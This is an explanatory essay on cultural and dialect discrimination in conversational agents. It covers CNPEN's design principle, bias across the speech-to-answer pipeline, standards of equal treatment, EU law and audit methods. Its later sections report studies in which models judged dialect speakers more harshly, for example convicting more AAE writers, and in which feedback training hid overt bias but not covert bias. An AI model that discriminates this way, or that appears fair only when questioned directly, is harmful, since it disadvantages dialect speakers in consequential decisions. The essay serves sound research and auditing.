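# Cultural discrimination in conversational agents and how developers can reduce it in algorithms, optimisation and data

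## How cultural discrimination enters a conversational agent

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a computer system that talks with people in natural language, in writing or speech. Companies and public services use these agents to answer customers, advise patients, teach pupils and interview job applicants, but the agents do not work equally well for everyone. Cultural discrimination here means treating people worse, intentionally or not, because of their language, dialect or cultural background. Developers choose an agent's texts, components and settings, and any of these choices can favour some speakers over others.

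*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), by the French national committee CNPEN, sets out ten design principles. Design Principle 2, on language bias, requires developers to find a technical solution to avoid discrimination, "especially cultural discrimination effects". The solution must cover how they implement the algorithm, which optimisation parameters (the settings that steer training) they select, and which training and validation data they choose "for the different conversational agent modules".

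CNPEN, the French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics, adopted the opinion on 15 September 2021 by unanimous vote of the members present, after the Prime Minister had referred the subject to it. The committee wrote primarily for computer science researchers, but also for industry leaders and public authorities. The "must" in Principle 2 is advice, because CNPEN had no power to make law. It worked under the CCNE, France's ethics council for the life sciences and health, until May 2024, when it was replaced by an independent consultative committee that also issues opinions (CCNE, 2024). A developer who ignores Principle 2 breaks no rule by that alone, but the resulting agent may well violate ordinary discrimination law.

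The principle is one sentence long and doesn't say how to test whether a developer has met it. Elsewhere in the opinion, CNPEN is stricter and says that a developer's claim that a system does not discriminate is not enough, and that bias has to be measured with quantitative indicators. The committee also concedes that developers may not know every bias in advance. Two years later, in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), CNPEN asked designers to run standardised tests for discrimination, including cultural discrimination, and to publish the results on the day they release a model.

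### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

The word "modules" reflects how engineers built agents in 2021, when a voice assistant was a chain of separate programs, many of which followed hand-written rules. Large language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, have since replaced the programs in the middle of the chain, and some newer agents handle sound and text in a single model. The tasks are much the same, and it helps to follow one message through them.

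Suppose a woman in Mombasa asks the agent on her phone, in Swahili, how much *mchele* to buy for sixty wedding guests. *Mchele* means uncooked rice; English has no single everyday word for it.

Speech recognition turns her speech into text. Engineers train this component on recordings paired with transcripts. If few of the recordings come from people who speak like her, it may transcribe a word incorrectly, and every later component will then process the wrong question. The data level matters most at this stage. CNPEN gives a similar example, in which a collection of voice profiles for a system that children will use contains only adult voices.

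The tokenizer then cuts the text into units called tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Developers make a choice here at each of the three levels. They choose a method of cutting (the algorithm), the number of different tokens the system may use (a parameter), and the sample of text the program uses to identify common strings of letters (the data). A Swahili word that is rare in the sample usually breaks into more tokens than its English counterpart.

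Next the language model converts each token into a list of numbers, weighs the tokens against one another, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The probabilities come from training, which has several stages.

In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts missing or following tokens well in an enormous body of unlabelled text. Most of this text comes from the web, where the amount of text in a language has little to do with how many people speak it. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) compares Wikipedia article counts from February 2023 with numbers of speakers. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had 78,361 articles, while Swahili, with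 about 80 million, had 76,417. Developers who want to cover many languages still end up with such imbalances. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 that a public and private consortium trained near Paris, covered 46 human languages, yet English made up 30% of its text and French 12.9%, according to CNPEN. Choosing which texts to collect is a data decision, the language mix (how often training draws on each language) is an optimisation parameter, and the structure of the network is part of the algorithm.

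Developers then fine-tune the agent by continuing its training on example questions with good answers. If nearly all the examples were originally written in English, the agent may plan the woman's wedding as a seated dinner with one plate per invited guest. Next, developers train the agent on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the agent towards answers that score well. CNPEN warned that manufacturers often give this work to poorly paid people who may not share the users' cultural references and who follow the manufacturer's instructions. Developers choose whose preferences to collect (data), how strongly to push the agent towards high scores (parameters), and whether to combine everyone's preferences into a single score (algorithm).

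Before the answer reaches her, a moderation filter checks it and her question for abuse or danger, and can misclassify a harmless local expression as an insult. A speech system then reads the answer aloud, perhaps in an accent she finds hard to follow.

Validation data affects all of these components. Developers keep it out of training and use it to choose between settings and versions of the model. If it contains no Swahili, they will pick the version that works best for speakers of other languages, and the validation results will not show that the choice left Swahili speakers worse off.

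Small differences in accuracy between speakers also compound along the chain. If five components fail independently and each handles 99% of one speaker's requests correctly, about 95% of those requests pass through all five without error. If each component handles 95% of another speaker's requests correctly, about 77% do. A gap of four percentage points in each component becomes a gap of about eighteen points overall. A better language model cannot restore words that speech recognition has already lost.

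Different people may control different parts of an agent's development. CNPEN distinguishes the developer from the "trainer", who selects data and optimises the learning, and from the manufacturer, who puts the agent on the market. A firm that builds its service on another company's model can usually change the fine-tuning examples and the filter, but cannot change the tokenizer or the pretraining text.

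### Language, dialect and culture

A language variety is any form of a language that a group shares, including the standard form taught in schools. Culture is distinct from language variety. The working definition in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) is the beliefs, values, traditions and practices associated with a specific group of people. A lawyer in Dakar and a farmer in Quebec may both write to an agent in French but have little else in common.

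Language models nonetheless tend to conflate language and culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) asked models the same everyday questions in several languages, used another model to judge the answers, and found that the choice of language changed the cultural context of the reply. This may help the woman in Mombasa, but it doesn't help a Swahili learner in Oslo, or an immigrant who writes in the language of her new country and wants advice that fits the customs of her old one.

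Researchers also find it hard to keep them apart. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture than on frameworks from social science. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to mark the boundary of a culture. They object that national borders are political and the people within them are not culturally uniform, and that the name of a language usually refers to its standard variety. A good score in "French" is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles the French spoken in Abidjan. In 28% of the 57 papers, the researchers acknowledged that their stand-in was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

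*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls countries and languages "partial windows", and they remain useful as such. Developers can easily label data by country and language, and a large gap in an agent's performance between two labels is a real warning. The absence of a gap proves much less, because the agent may serve speakers of a dialect or members of a minority badly even when its average performance is good. Neither label reliably indicates what a particular user wants. This also complicates CNPEN's separate request, in Design Principle 9, that developers adapt agents to the cultural codes of different parts of the world.

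### Three kinds of harm

Poorer service is the most obvious form of cultural discrimination. *MAKIEval* (2025), a test of cultural awareness, set aside its experiments in native African languages after open-source models produced very poor text in Hausa and Yoruba that often had nothing to do with the request. That was a reasonable decision for a study of cultural content, but it means that a language that models handle badly enough can be dropped from the tests that would have recorded the failure.

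An agent can also demean people while writing fluently. Asked for a comic sketch set in an office, it may give the regional accent to the fool. This harm is hard to train away because the usual remedy, adding cultural facts, can make it worse. Many projects mine the web for such facts, in the form "in this group, people believe that". Zhou and colleagues argue that this mining mostly collects stereotypes, or what writers associate with a group, and only incidentally how its members live. A developer who adds these "facts" to serve a group better may end up with an agent that caricatures it. Users' preferences about service and portrayal can also differ. Some dialect speakers want a system to understand their dialect but would rather it did not answer in it.

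The most serious harm is an unfair decision about a person. CNPEN gives the example of people who are treated less favourably than others when they apply for a job or housing. An agent that interviews and ranks applicants might place a candidate who uses a dialect below one who describes the same experience in the standard language. The committee's list of grounds for discrimination includes age, sex, gender, disability and skin colour, but not language. Yet the way a person writes often reveals where they come from, and experiments have found that language models produce harsher judgements of people who write in a dialect, even when nobody names the group. Rejected candidates see only the outcome, so this harm is harder to notice than a garbled answer.

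### A preference fixed in the design

More data looks like the obvious cure for much of this. Bella and colleagues argue that there is a part of the problem it cannot reach, which they call language modelling bias: a preference for certain languages, usually unintended, that developers have built into the technology itself. In their definition, a technology has this bias if it performs some operation distinctly better on utterances in one language it supports than on analogous utterances in another. To measure it they take the performance score for each language and divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean:

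b = σ / μ

A system that does equally well in every language scores zero.

Taken literally, the definition makes every system biased, as they admit, because no system has equally good data in any two languages. They are interested in the bias that remains when the data are equal. The clearest demonstration involves multilingual lexical databases, which link words across languages by meaning. One of these, the Open Multilingual Wordnet, links words in every other language to a list of English word meanings. Bella and colleagues took 32 concepts from areas where languages differ widely, in nine languages, and calculated the share of correct links each database could represent if it were complete. For the English-centred database, the share was 68% in English and between 49% and 51% in the Asian languages, with a bias of 0.120. A database built around Hindi favoured Indian languages instead.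 The second version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet, whose concepts are no longer tied to one language, reached 86% to 92% across the languages, with a bias of 0.023.

Swahili and Japanese each have separate words for uncooked and cooked rice. In a database that connects the two languages through English, all four words are linked to the single meaning "rice", so *mchele*, the Swahili word for the raw grain, can be translated into Japanese as the cooked dish. Adding another hundred languages doesn't fix this, because they would be connected through the same English meaning; the database needs a different structure. Machine translation of the period made similar errors. It translated "This rice is tasty" into Swahili as "This raw rice is tasty". Hungarian has different words for an elder and a younger brother, and "My brother is three years younger than me" was translated as a statement about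 an elder brother who was three years younger.

The proof from databases does not transfer directly to present-day agents, because a neural language model contains no fixed list of English concepts. Bella and colleagues also computed the bias of five older models on question answering in twelve languages, nine of them European. It fell from 0.31 for a small version of Google's PaLM to 0.08 for a large one, and to 0.05 for its successor, PaLM 2, the most capable of the five. They say that these figures depend largely on training data and do not isolate the effect of design. If anything, the drop suggests that scale and data can close much of a gap on common tasks. A narrower part of the argument still holds and is important, namely that a tokenizer or a network structure may suit some languages better than others. To find out, developers have to train different designs on balanced data and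 compare them.

A system that fails everyone equally scores zero on this measure, the best possible value, and the score does not identify the disadvantaged group. The score also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rates. If a system's accuracy is 90% in one language and 80% in another, the bias is about 0.08, but the corresponding error rates of 10% and 20% give 0.47. The value of 0.49 that Bella and colleagues report for Google Translate on words for relatives is based on a measure of error, so it cannot be compared with the database's 0.120.

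Their own database, the Universal Knowledge Core, has a bias of zero by design because it can hold both shared concepts and words that exist in only one language. They acknowledge that its contents lag behind its design. Only 7% of its vocabularies have more than 1,000 words, and its web of concepts began as a copy of an English one. A database with a fair structure but few Swahili words serves Swahili speakers no better than a fuller one that cannot represent their words.

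The engineering rests on a moral claim that such a preference wrongs people even when nobody refuses them service. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers, and Bella and colleagues invoke the idea when they tie the ability to express oneself in one's own language to human dignity. The reasoning is roughly that languages carry distinctions that matter to their speakers. A speaker in South India, for instance, chooses among sixteen words for a cousin, and choosing correctly is part of good manners. If a tool can represent only the distinctions English makes, these speakers have to simplify what they mean in order to use it, which English speakers never have to do. As more of public life passes through such tools, people have to adopt one community's distinctions in order to take part.

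There are reasons to resist the strongest version of this complaint. English speakers can say "uncooked rice", so English lacks only a short expression for the idea. Fricker's best-known cases concern people who have no concept for what is happening to them, whereas Swahili speakers have the concept but the tool drops it. Bella and colleagues also acknowledge that shared trade languages, among which they count Swahili, bring benefits. The complaint is strongest where people cannot avoid the tool and the lost distinction affects the outcome, as it could in a medical consultation or an asylum interview.

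They ask the makers of technology to be open about which preferences do harm, whom they harm and why a given one needs correcting, and to let the affected communities share in the decisions. They do not ask for technology without bias, which they consider a deceptive goal because all data reflect somebody's point of view. Under Principle 2, the developer has to judge which preferences are harmful and need correcting before changing the algorithm, the parameters or the data.

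## Deciding what equal treatment requires

A developer needs a standard of equal treatment to decide which differences do harm, and has to choose it before measuring anything. An agent can meet one reasonable standard and fail another in the same conversation. Research on dialect and culture uses at least three standards.

The simplest is invariance, which requires the same decision for inputs that mean the same. Developers test it with matched pairs: two inputs with the same meaning that differ only in language variety or in a cultural cue, such as a name. If x and x′ are the two versions and f is the agent's decision, invariance requires, for every pair,

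f(x) = f(x′)

This suits scores, rankings and labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies it to African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. Six models labelled tweets in AAE and their translations into standard American English as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, though some of these differences may come from the translations.

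Invariance is harder to apply when an agent writes text. In another test from the same work, the researchers gave six models the words "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two possible continuations, "I'm going to stay in my room" and "Imma stay in my room". Five of the six chose the standard version. The researchers count this as bias because, in their view, a "dialect-invariant" model continues each text in that text's dialect. So they want identical outputs in the first test and different outputs in the second. A developer who adopts invariance has to specify whether it covers the substance of an answer, its wording or both.

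Equal quality of service requires answers to be equally good for every group, even if the answers differ. Quality might mean accuracy, or the share of requests that the agent completes. An agent can meet this standard by treating people differently, for instance by asking a clarifying question when it is unsure of a dialect expression. The standard also needs a minimum level of quality, since a developer could otherwise close a gap by making the service worse for the best-served group.

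Conditional adaptation requires answers to change with the cultural context and to stay neutral without one. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for retraining models towards this goal, sets two targets. It compares how highly a model ranks a local item, such as the Korean rice drink sikhye, and a foreign one, such as espresso. The foreign item should rank higher in 0% of comparisons after the words "A representative Korean dessert drink" and in 50% after "Alone at home, drinking". Aiming for 50% everywhere would remove the preference for sikhye even when the user had asked for something Korean.

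What equal treatment requires depends heavily on what counts as a cultural cue. Lee and colleagues test models in Arabic and nine Asian languages, but they treat a sentence as neutral unless it explicitly refers to a country, region or tradition, so writing in Korean does not count as a cue. This rule helps a Korean speaker who wants an espresso, but another developer could reasonably assume that most people who ask about dinner in Korean mean a Korean dinner.

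### One user, two requests

Suppose a cook in Atlanta writes in AAE to an agent: "I been running the kitchen at my job, and now they hiring a manager. Help me write the letter." A week later she asks for a menu for her wedding. A second cook, with the same experience, makes both requests in standard English.

For the letter, the requirements mostly agree. Invariance requires that both letters make the same case for the same post. If the agent renders the first cook's opening as "I was running the kitchen", it fails on both invariance and quality, because she still runs it and the employer will think she has left. Conditional adaptation changes nothing, because her request doesn't call for cultural content. The requirements conflict over wording. A developer who wants the agent to match each user's dialect would have it draft her letter in AAE, and an employer might hold that against her.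 A letter in standard English probably serves her better, although the agent can discuss it with her in whichever variety she prefers.

The menu is harder to decide, because strict invariance would give both cooks the same one. The agent's default menu will resemble the weddings that its training text describes most often, and if these are more like the second cook's wedding, the same menu will serve the first cook less well. The agent could instead treat the first cook's dialect as a cue and suggest soul food. She might be delighted, or she might wonder why the agent guessed her race when she had asked about catering.

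Under conditional adaptation as Lee and colleagues define it, the agent would wait until she mentioned, say, the dishes her grandmother cooked in Louisiana. The two requests would then contain different information and no longer form a matched pair, so different menus would be consistent with invariance. This resolves the conflict in principle, but the first cook has to explain her background to get what the second receives by default. Having the agent ask both cooks about their guests and the food they like would be fairer, though it would add a question. And if the agent knows little about Louisiana cooking, it can follow her cue and still produce a poor menu.

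### Adapting to cultural codes

CNPEN's opinion contains a similar tension. In Design Principle 2, CNPEN warns against differences in how agents behave between cultures, but in Principle 9 it asks developers to fit agents to local "cultural codes", including conventions for showing emotion. CNPEN gives the example of small talk, which some cultures expect at the start of a friendly relationship and others regard as insincere.

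Principles 2 and 9 are compatible as long as Principle 9 governs manners and Principle 2 governs what people receive. An agent can chat about the family before explaining a loan to one customer and go straight to the interest rate with another, provided that it offers both the same rate. But manner can affect substance. If an agent softens a medical warning because local custom favours indirect speech, the patient may miss the danger. CNPEN accepts that its principles can conflict in practice and wants developers to decide case by case, respecting proportionality and fundamental rights.

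One reason to adapt agents to their users' cultures is that every agent already follows some culture's manners. In *Towards interculturally adaptive conversational AI*, Brandt and Hazel (2024) point out that designers who script conversations from their own habits build those habits into the product, so users from other groups have to adapt. About 90% of the research on conversational interface design between 2017 and 2022 drew on participants from Europe and North America. They also cite research on voice assistants in which native speakers blamed the device for problems, while second-language speakers blamed their own English. A developer who waits for complaints may therefore hear little from the users the design serves worst.

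Brandt and Hazel hope for systems that adapt when they detect a language, a variety or even a particular way of phrasing a request. Detection can help a shopping agent recognise that a British customer asking for red pants wants underwear and an American wants trousers. But models often misidentify varieties. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to identify which of nine national varieties of English appeared in conversations that the researchers had generated. The best models averaged around 70% accuracy, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. Models tended to mistake Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British, and Canadian and Philippine English for American. An agent that adapted on this basis would often treat speakers of smaller varieties as members of the two dominant groups. Even when correctly identified, a user's variety of English is little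 guide to other preferences, such as what they want to eat at a wedding.

National labels are as coarse here as in the cultural datasets that Zhou and colleagues criticised. *DialectLLM* treats each country as having one dialect, although it acknowledges that dialects vary within countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) counts the preferences of whole countries, including South Africa and Mexico, as those of "minorities".

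An agent can still stereotype users when it identifies their dialect correctly. For *DialectLLM*, linguists rated grammatical features of their own dialects twice, once for how common they are among speakers and once for whether a model should produce them. Depending on the dialect, they ruled out up to 90% of the features in a standard linguistic database. All of them accepted the filler "like" as common in speech, but none wanted a model to write it. An earlier conversion tool had made an Irish speaker say "thou", which the Irish annotators considered archaic. *DialectLLM* concludes that developers should separate the features an agent must understand from the much smaller set it may use. This rule is sound, and it largely spares developers from having to choose between ignoring a dialect and imitating it.

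Local customs can be unfair. Employers in some countries expect a photograph, a date of birth and marital status on a CV. An agent that follows this custom helps an applicant look professional, but also gives the employer the information needed to reject her for being married, older or dark-skinned. CNPEN says that affective agents, which detect or simulate emotion, must respect the values of their users' cultures. It does not say whose values count when members of a culture disagree. Its insistence on fundamental rights at least means that a custom can shape how an agent addresses someone but cannot justify giving that person less help.

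### What dialect speakers want

Some of these questions are for users to answer, and researchers have mostly put them to Black Americans. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 of them and watched them use writing tools. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs typing gossip to a close friend, and ChatGPT then continued the story in what was meant to be the same voice.

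The participants disliked the corrections. Several said it was hurtful to see a red line under their own names or under words they had spelled as they intended, and one asked, "it's incorrect to who?" Few liked the imitation. One gave it an "A for effort", while another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the way Black characters spoke in 1970s films. Yet two others wanted tools to communicate in AAE, and many valued help sounding professional, including in job applications. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

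For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans. Respondents read scenarios such as a work assistant, a customer-service agent and text-message completion, and chose whether the system should always use standard English, always use African American English (AAE), detect the user's variety automatically, or let the user switch. Most answers favoured either standard English or a switch. Standard English was the most popular choice for email, while automatic detection had more support for text messages.

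Poor imitation may explain some of the reluctance, but probably not all of it. Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge AAE from three models that were given a few authentic examples. On average, the judges found it about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and mostly inoffensive, though they found Llama 3's continuations of tweets slightly mocking.

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested behaviour as well as opinion. In their study, 498 AAE speakers watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, with suggestions from one agent that wrote in AAE and another that wrote in standard English. Participants relied slightly more on the standard-English agent (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it more (by 0.19), although the researchers had expected them to rely more on the agent that used their own dialect.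 The 487 speakers of Queer slang showed no clear preference, but they felt a stronger sense of company with the agent that used the slang. The suggestions were stock phrases translated by GPT-4, and a factual quiz is a fairly formal setting, so the result is more relevant to the cook's letter than to a chat about her wedding.

Together, these studies support building models that understand dialect everywhere, answer in standard English by default, and let users switch. Current models already come close to this default, but because of their training rather than a lack of ability. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found that one open model used AAE features at 57% of their natural rate when asked to, and at about 1% otherwise. They also warn that uniform replies don't prove equal treatment. In all ten model families they examined, training on preferences favoured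 matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singapore's colloquial English, even though the finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English.

### What the law adds

The legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination helps with the choice. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

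A hiring agent that lowers an applicant's score because her name sounds Nigerian discriminates directly. One that deducts points for every non-standard verb applies the same rule to all applicants, but may discriminate indirectly if members of one ethnic group use such verbs more often. The employer could perhaps justify the rule for a copy editor but would struggle to do so for a cook, so invariance has an exception where the job requires command of the standard language. CNPEN's example of indirect discrimination is a chatbot that keeps learning during a recruitment round and so disadvantages the early candidates. This would be indirect discrimination in the legal sense only if those candidates came disproportionately from a protected group.

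The directive does not list dialect as a protected ground, so a claimant has to show that the dialect is linked to ethnic origin. Since 2016, French law has also protected the ability to express oneself in a language other than French, but this ground does not obviously cover dialects of French.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm, but Article 10, on data, covers only high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must identify gaps in their training, validation and test data, examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also suit the people the system is meant to be used on and the geographical and social setting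 it is meant for.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring and education among the uses in Annex III of the Act. An agent that interviews and ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that helps a cook write a letter or plan a menu ordinarily would not, even if it handles the cook's dialect badly.

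These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the EU postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also widen the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and mitigate bias, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. Without such data, a provider can hardly check whether an agent scores ethnic groups differently.

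Article 10 does not name a measure of equality. The 2021 draft had the same gap, and CNPEN asked whether providers should test for equality of opportunity, equality of outcome or something else. The choice of measure can determine whether an agent passes. A hiring agent would pass a test of invariance if it gave both members of every matched pair the same score. It could still shortlist 30% of one group and 20% of another, and so fail a test of equal outcomes, because the second group has had fewer chances to gain the experience that the agent rewards.

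## Measuring unequal treatment across languages, dialects and cultures

An audit can show whether an agent meets the developer's chosen standard of equal treatment. The auditor gives the agent inputs that differ in language, dialect or culture and compares the results. Most audits test invariance, which means they check whether the agent makes the same decision for both inputs in a matched pair. They use this test because a good pair differs in only one way, so the auditor knows what caused a different decision.

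### Running an audit

The auditor first chooses which groups the agent will serve or judge, dividing them more finely than by language. For an agent that screens job applicants in Munich, the auditor might separately test people who write with Bavarian features and people who learned German as adults. The auditor also chooses tasks, which should be close to the agent's real work. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates culturally agnostic requests, such as the boiling point of water, from culturally laden ones, such as a typical breakfast dish. Tests of invariance suit agnostic requests and decisions about people, but laden requests need another kind of test.

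The auditor next prepares matched pairs. It is best to start from text that speakers of the dialect wrote themselves, ask people who know both varieties to write the standard version, and have others check that the two mean the same thing. The auditor then submits each version in a separate conversation, with the same instructions and settings. Agents' responses are partly random, and a small change in the instructions can alter a decision, so careful auditors repeat each run and try several wordings of the instructions. They record the outcome that matters for the task, such as an invitation to interview or, in speech recognition, the share of words the system gets wrong.

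Suppose an agent decides which job applicants to invite to an interview, and an auditor runs 500 matched pairs, each consisting of one application written in a dialect and in the standard variety. The agent invites 62% of the applicants who use the standard and 54% of those who use the dialect. Counting the pairs by outcome gives:

| | Dialect version invited | Dialect version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
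| Standard version invited | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Standard version rejected | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

In 400 pairs, both versions got the same decision. In the other 100 the decision changed with the variety, 70 times in favour of the standard and 30 times in favour of the dialect. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, divided by the number of pairs:

gap = (70 − 30) / 500 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

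Another 500 applications would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary from one such set to the next:

standard error = √(70 + 30 − (70 − 30)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.02

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from about 4 to 12 points and excludes zero. A simpler check uses only the 100 decisions that changed. If dialect made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split of 70 to 30 or more uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 repetitions.

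With only 50 pairs and the same rates, seven decisions would favour the standard and three the dialect. The gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 20, and ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. This result wouldn't show that the agent treats the two unequally, but it wouldn't show equal treatment either, since a gap of 15 points would fit the data just as well as no gap. If the true rates are those in the example, the auditor needs roughly 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

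These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Fifty applications, each submitted with ten sets of instructions, do not count as 500 independent pairs. An auditor who tests twenty dialects at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent is fair to all of them, so they need a stricter threshold. With 50,000 pairs, a gap of half a point would easily be statistically significant, and the auditor would have to decide whether a gap that small matters.

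The average can also hide inconsistency. In the example, the agent decided differently on the two versions in 20% of pairs, but the 30 decisions that favoured the dialect offset 30 of those that favoured the standard. Some of these differences are probably random. The auditor can estimate how many by submitting the same version twice and counting how often the decision changes.

### Matched guise probing

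A model shows covert dialect bias when it judges people more harshly for how they write or speak, without being told their group. Asking the model for its opinion of the group will not reveal this bias. Sociolinguists had the same difficulty with people, and around 1960 they developed the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. The listeners believe they are judging individuals, but their ratings also reflect their attitudes to the languages or dialects.

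Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models; the journal *Nature* published the final version that August. They took 2,019 AAE tweets with standard American English translations and inserted each text into a sentence such as: A person who says "…" tends to be. They then read off the probability that the model gave to a trait word, such as "lazy", as the next word. Race never appeared in the sentence. For a trait x and n pairs, the association score is

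q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x after the AAE text) / p(x after the standard text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the trait more strongly with AAE. Because the score uses a ratio, it does not depend on how common the word is in general. The researchers repeated the measurement with several sentence frames. They also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each variety, because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different subjects. The matched and unmatched data gave broadly the same results.

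The researchers compared the models' associations with a series of studies, the first from 1933, in which Americans picked adjectives from a list to describe ethnic groups. For three of the five model families, the adjectives most strongly tied to African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", all among the five that Americans chose most often for Black people in 1933 and 1951. When GPT-4 was asked directly about Black people, its five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but when it was given only AAE text, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

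The same method can measure which jobs models associate with speakers. The models associated AAE least with jobs that usually require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, or jobs in music and comedy. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, though the strength of the association accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

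In mock trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant, drawn from the same tweets and unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose text was in AAE and 62.1% of those whose text was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision, although a court would not decide a case this way and the effect might be smaller or larger with real evidence.

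Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text could explain the results. Each of eight features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future, evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

Because the twelve models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the researchers could also test two possible remedies, larger models and human feedback. Larger models predicted African American English (AAE) text better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. The researchers then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. Human feedback hid the overt bias but left the covert bias largely in place. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits linked to Black people by name rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For traits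 linked to AAE text, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI changed more than the feedback between them. A result within chance also does not rule out a modest improvement. The comparison is still strong evidence against relying on direct questions, because a developer who tested only GPT-3.5's explicit statements about Black people would have concluded that training had solved the problem.

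### Newer models and other dialects

Evidence from German suggests that these older results still hold, even though developers have since trained models much more heavily to avoid offensive answers. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia passages in seven varieties from Low German to Bavarian. GPT-4o translated the passages into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

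In one task, the model saw a dialect passage by one writer and its standard-language counterpart by another, and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the two writers. The bias score adds the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype to the same share for the standard writer, then subtracts 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on education because it gave every "uneducated" adjective to the dialect writer and every "educated" one to the standard writer. In a second task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then decided, for instance, which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. Here GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so more than 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype.

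The design inflates these startling scores. The model has to assign one writer to each stall and cannot answer that the passages are irrelevant, so even a slight leaning can produce a score near 1 if it is consistent. The score therefore reflects how consistently the model leans one way, and is a poor guide to how many points a Bavarian applicant would lose in a real assessment. German dialects are also mainly spoken, so encyclopaedia articles are an unusual use of them.

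The evidence for the direction of the bias is much stronger. Bui and colleagues made a noisy copy of each standard passage by altering words at random with a probability of 50%. The models were more biased against dialect than against noise on every trait except friendliness. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones in the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for English.

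Bui and colleagues found that bias usually increased when the prompt stated that a person "writes in Alemannic German dialect" instead of showing a sample. This seems to contradict the American result on explicit labels, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race rather than a way of writing. Safety training has concentrated on race and sex, so models may well have learned to speak politely of Black people but not of dialect speakers.

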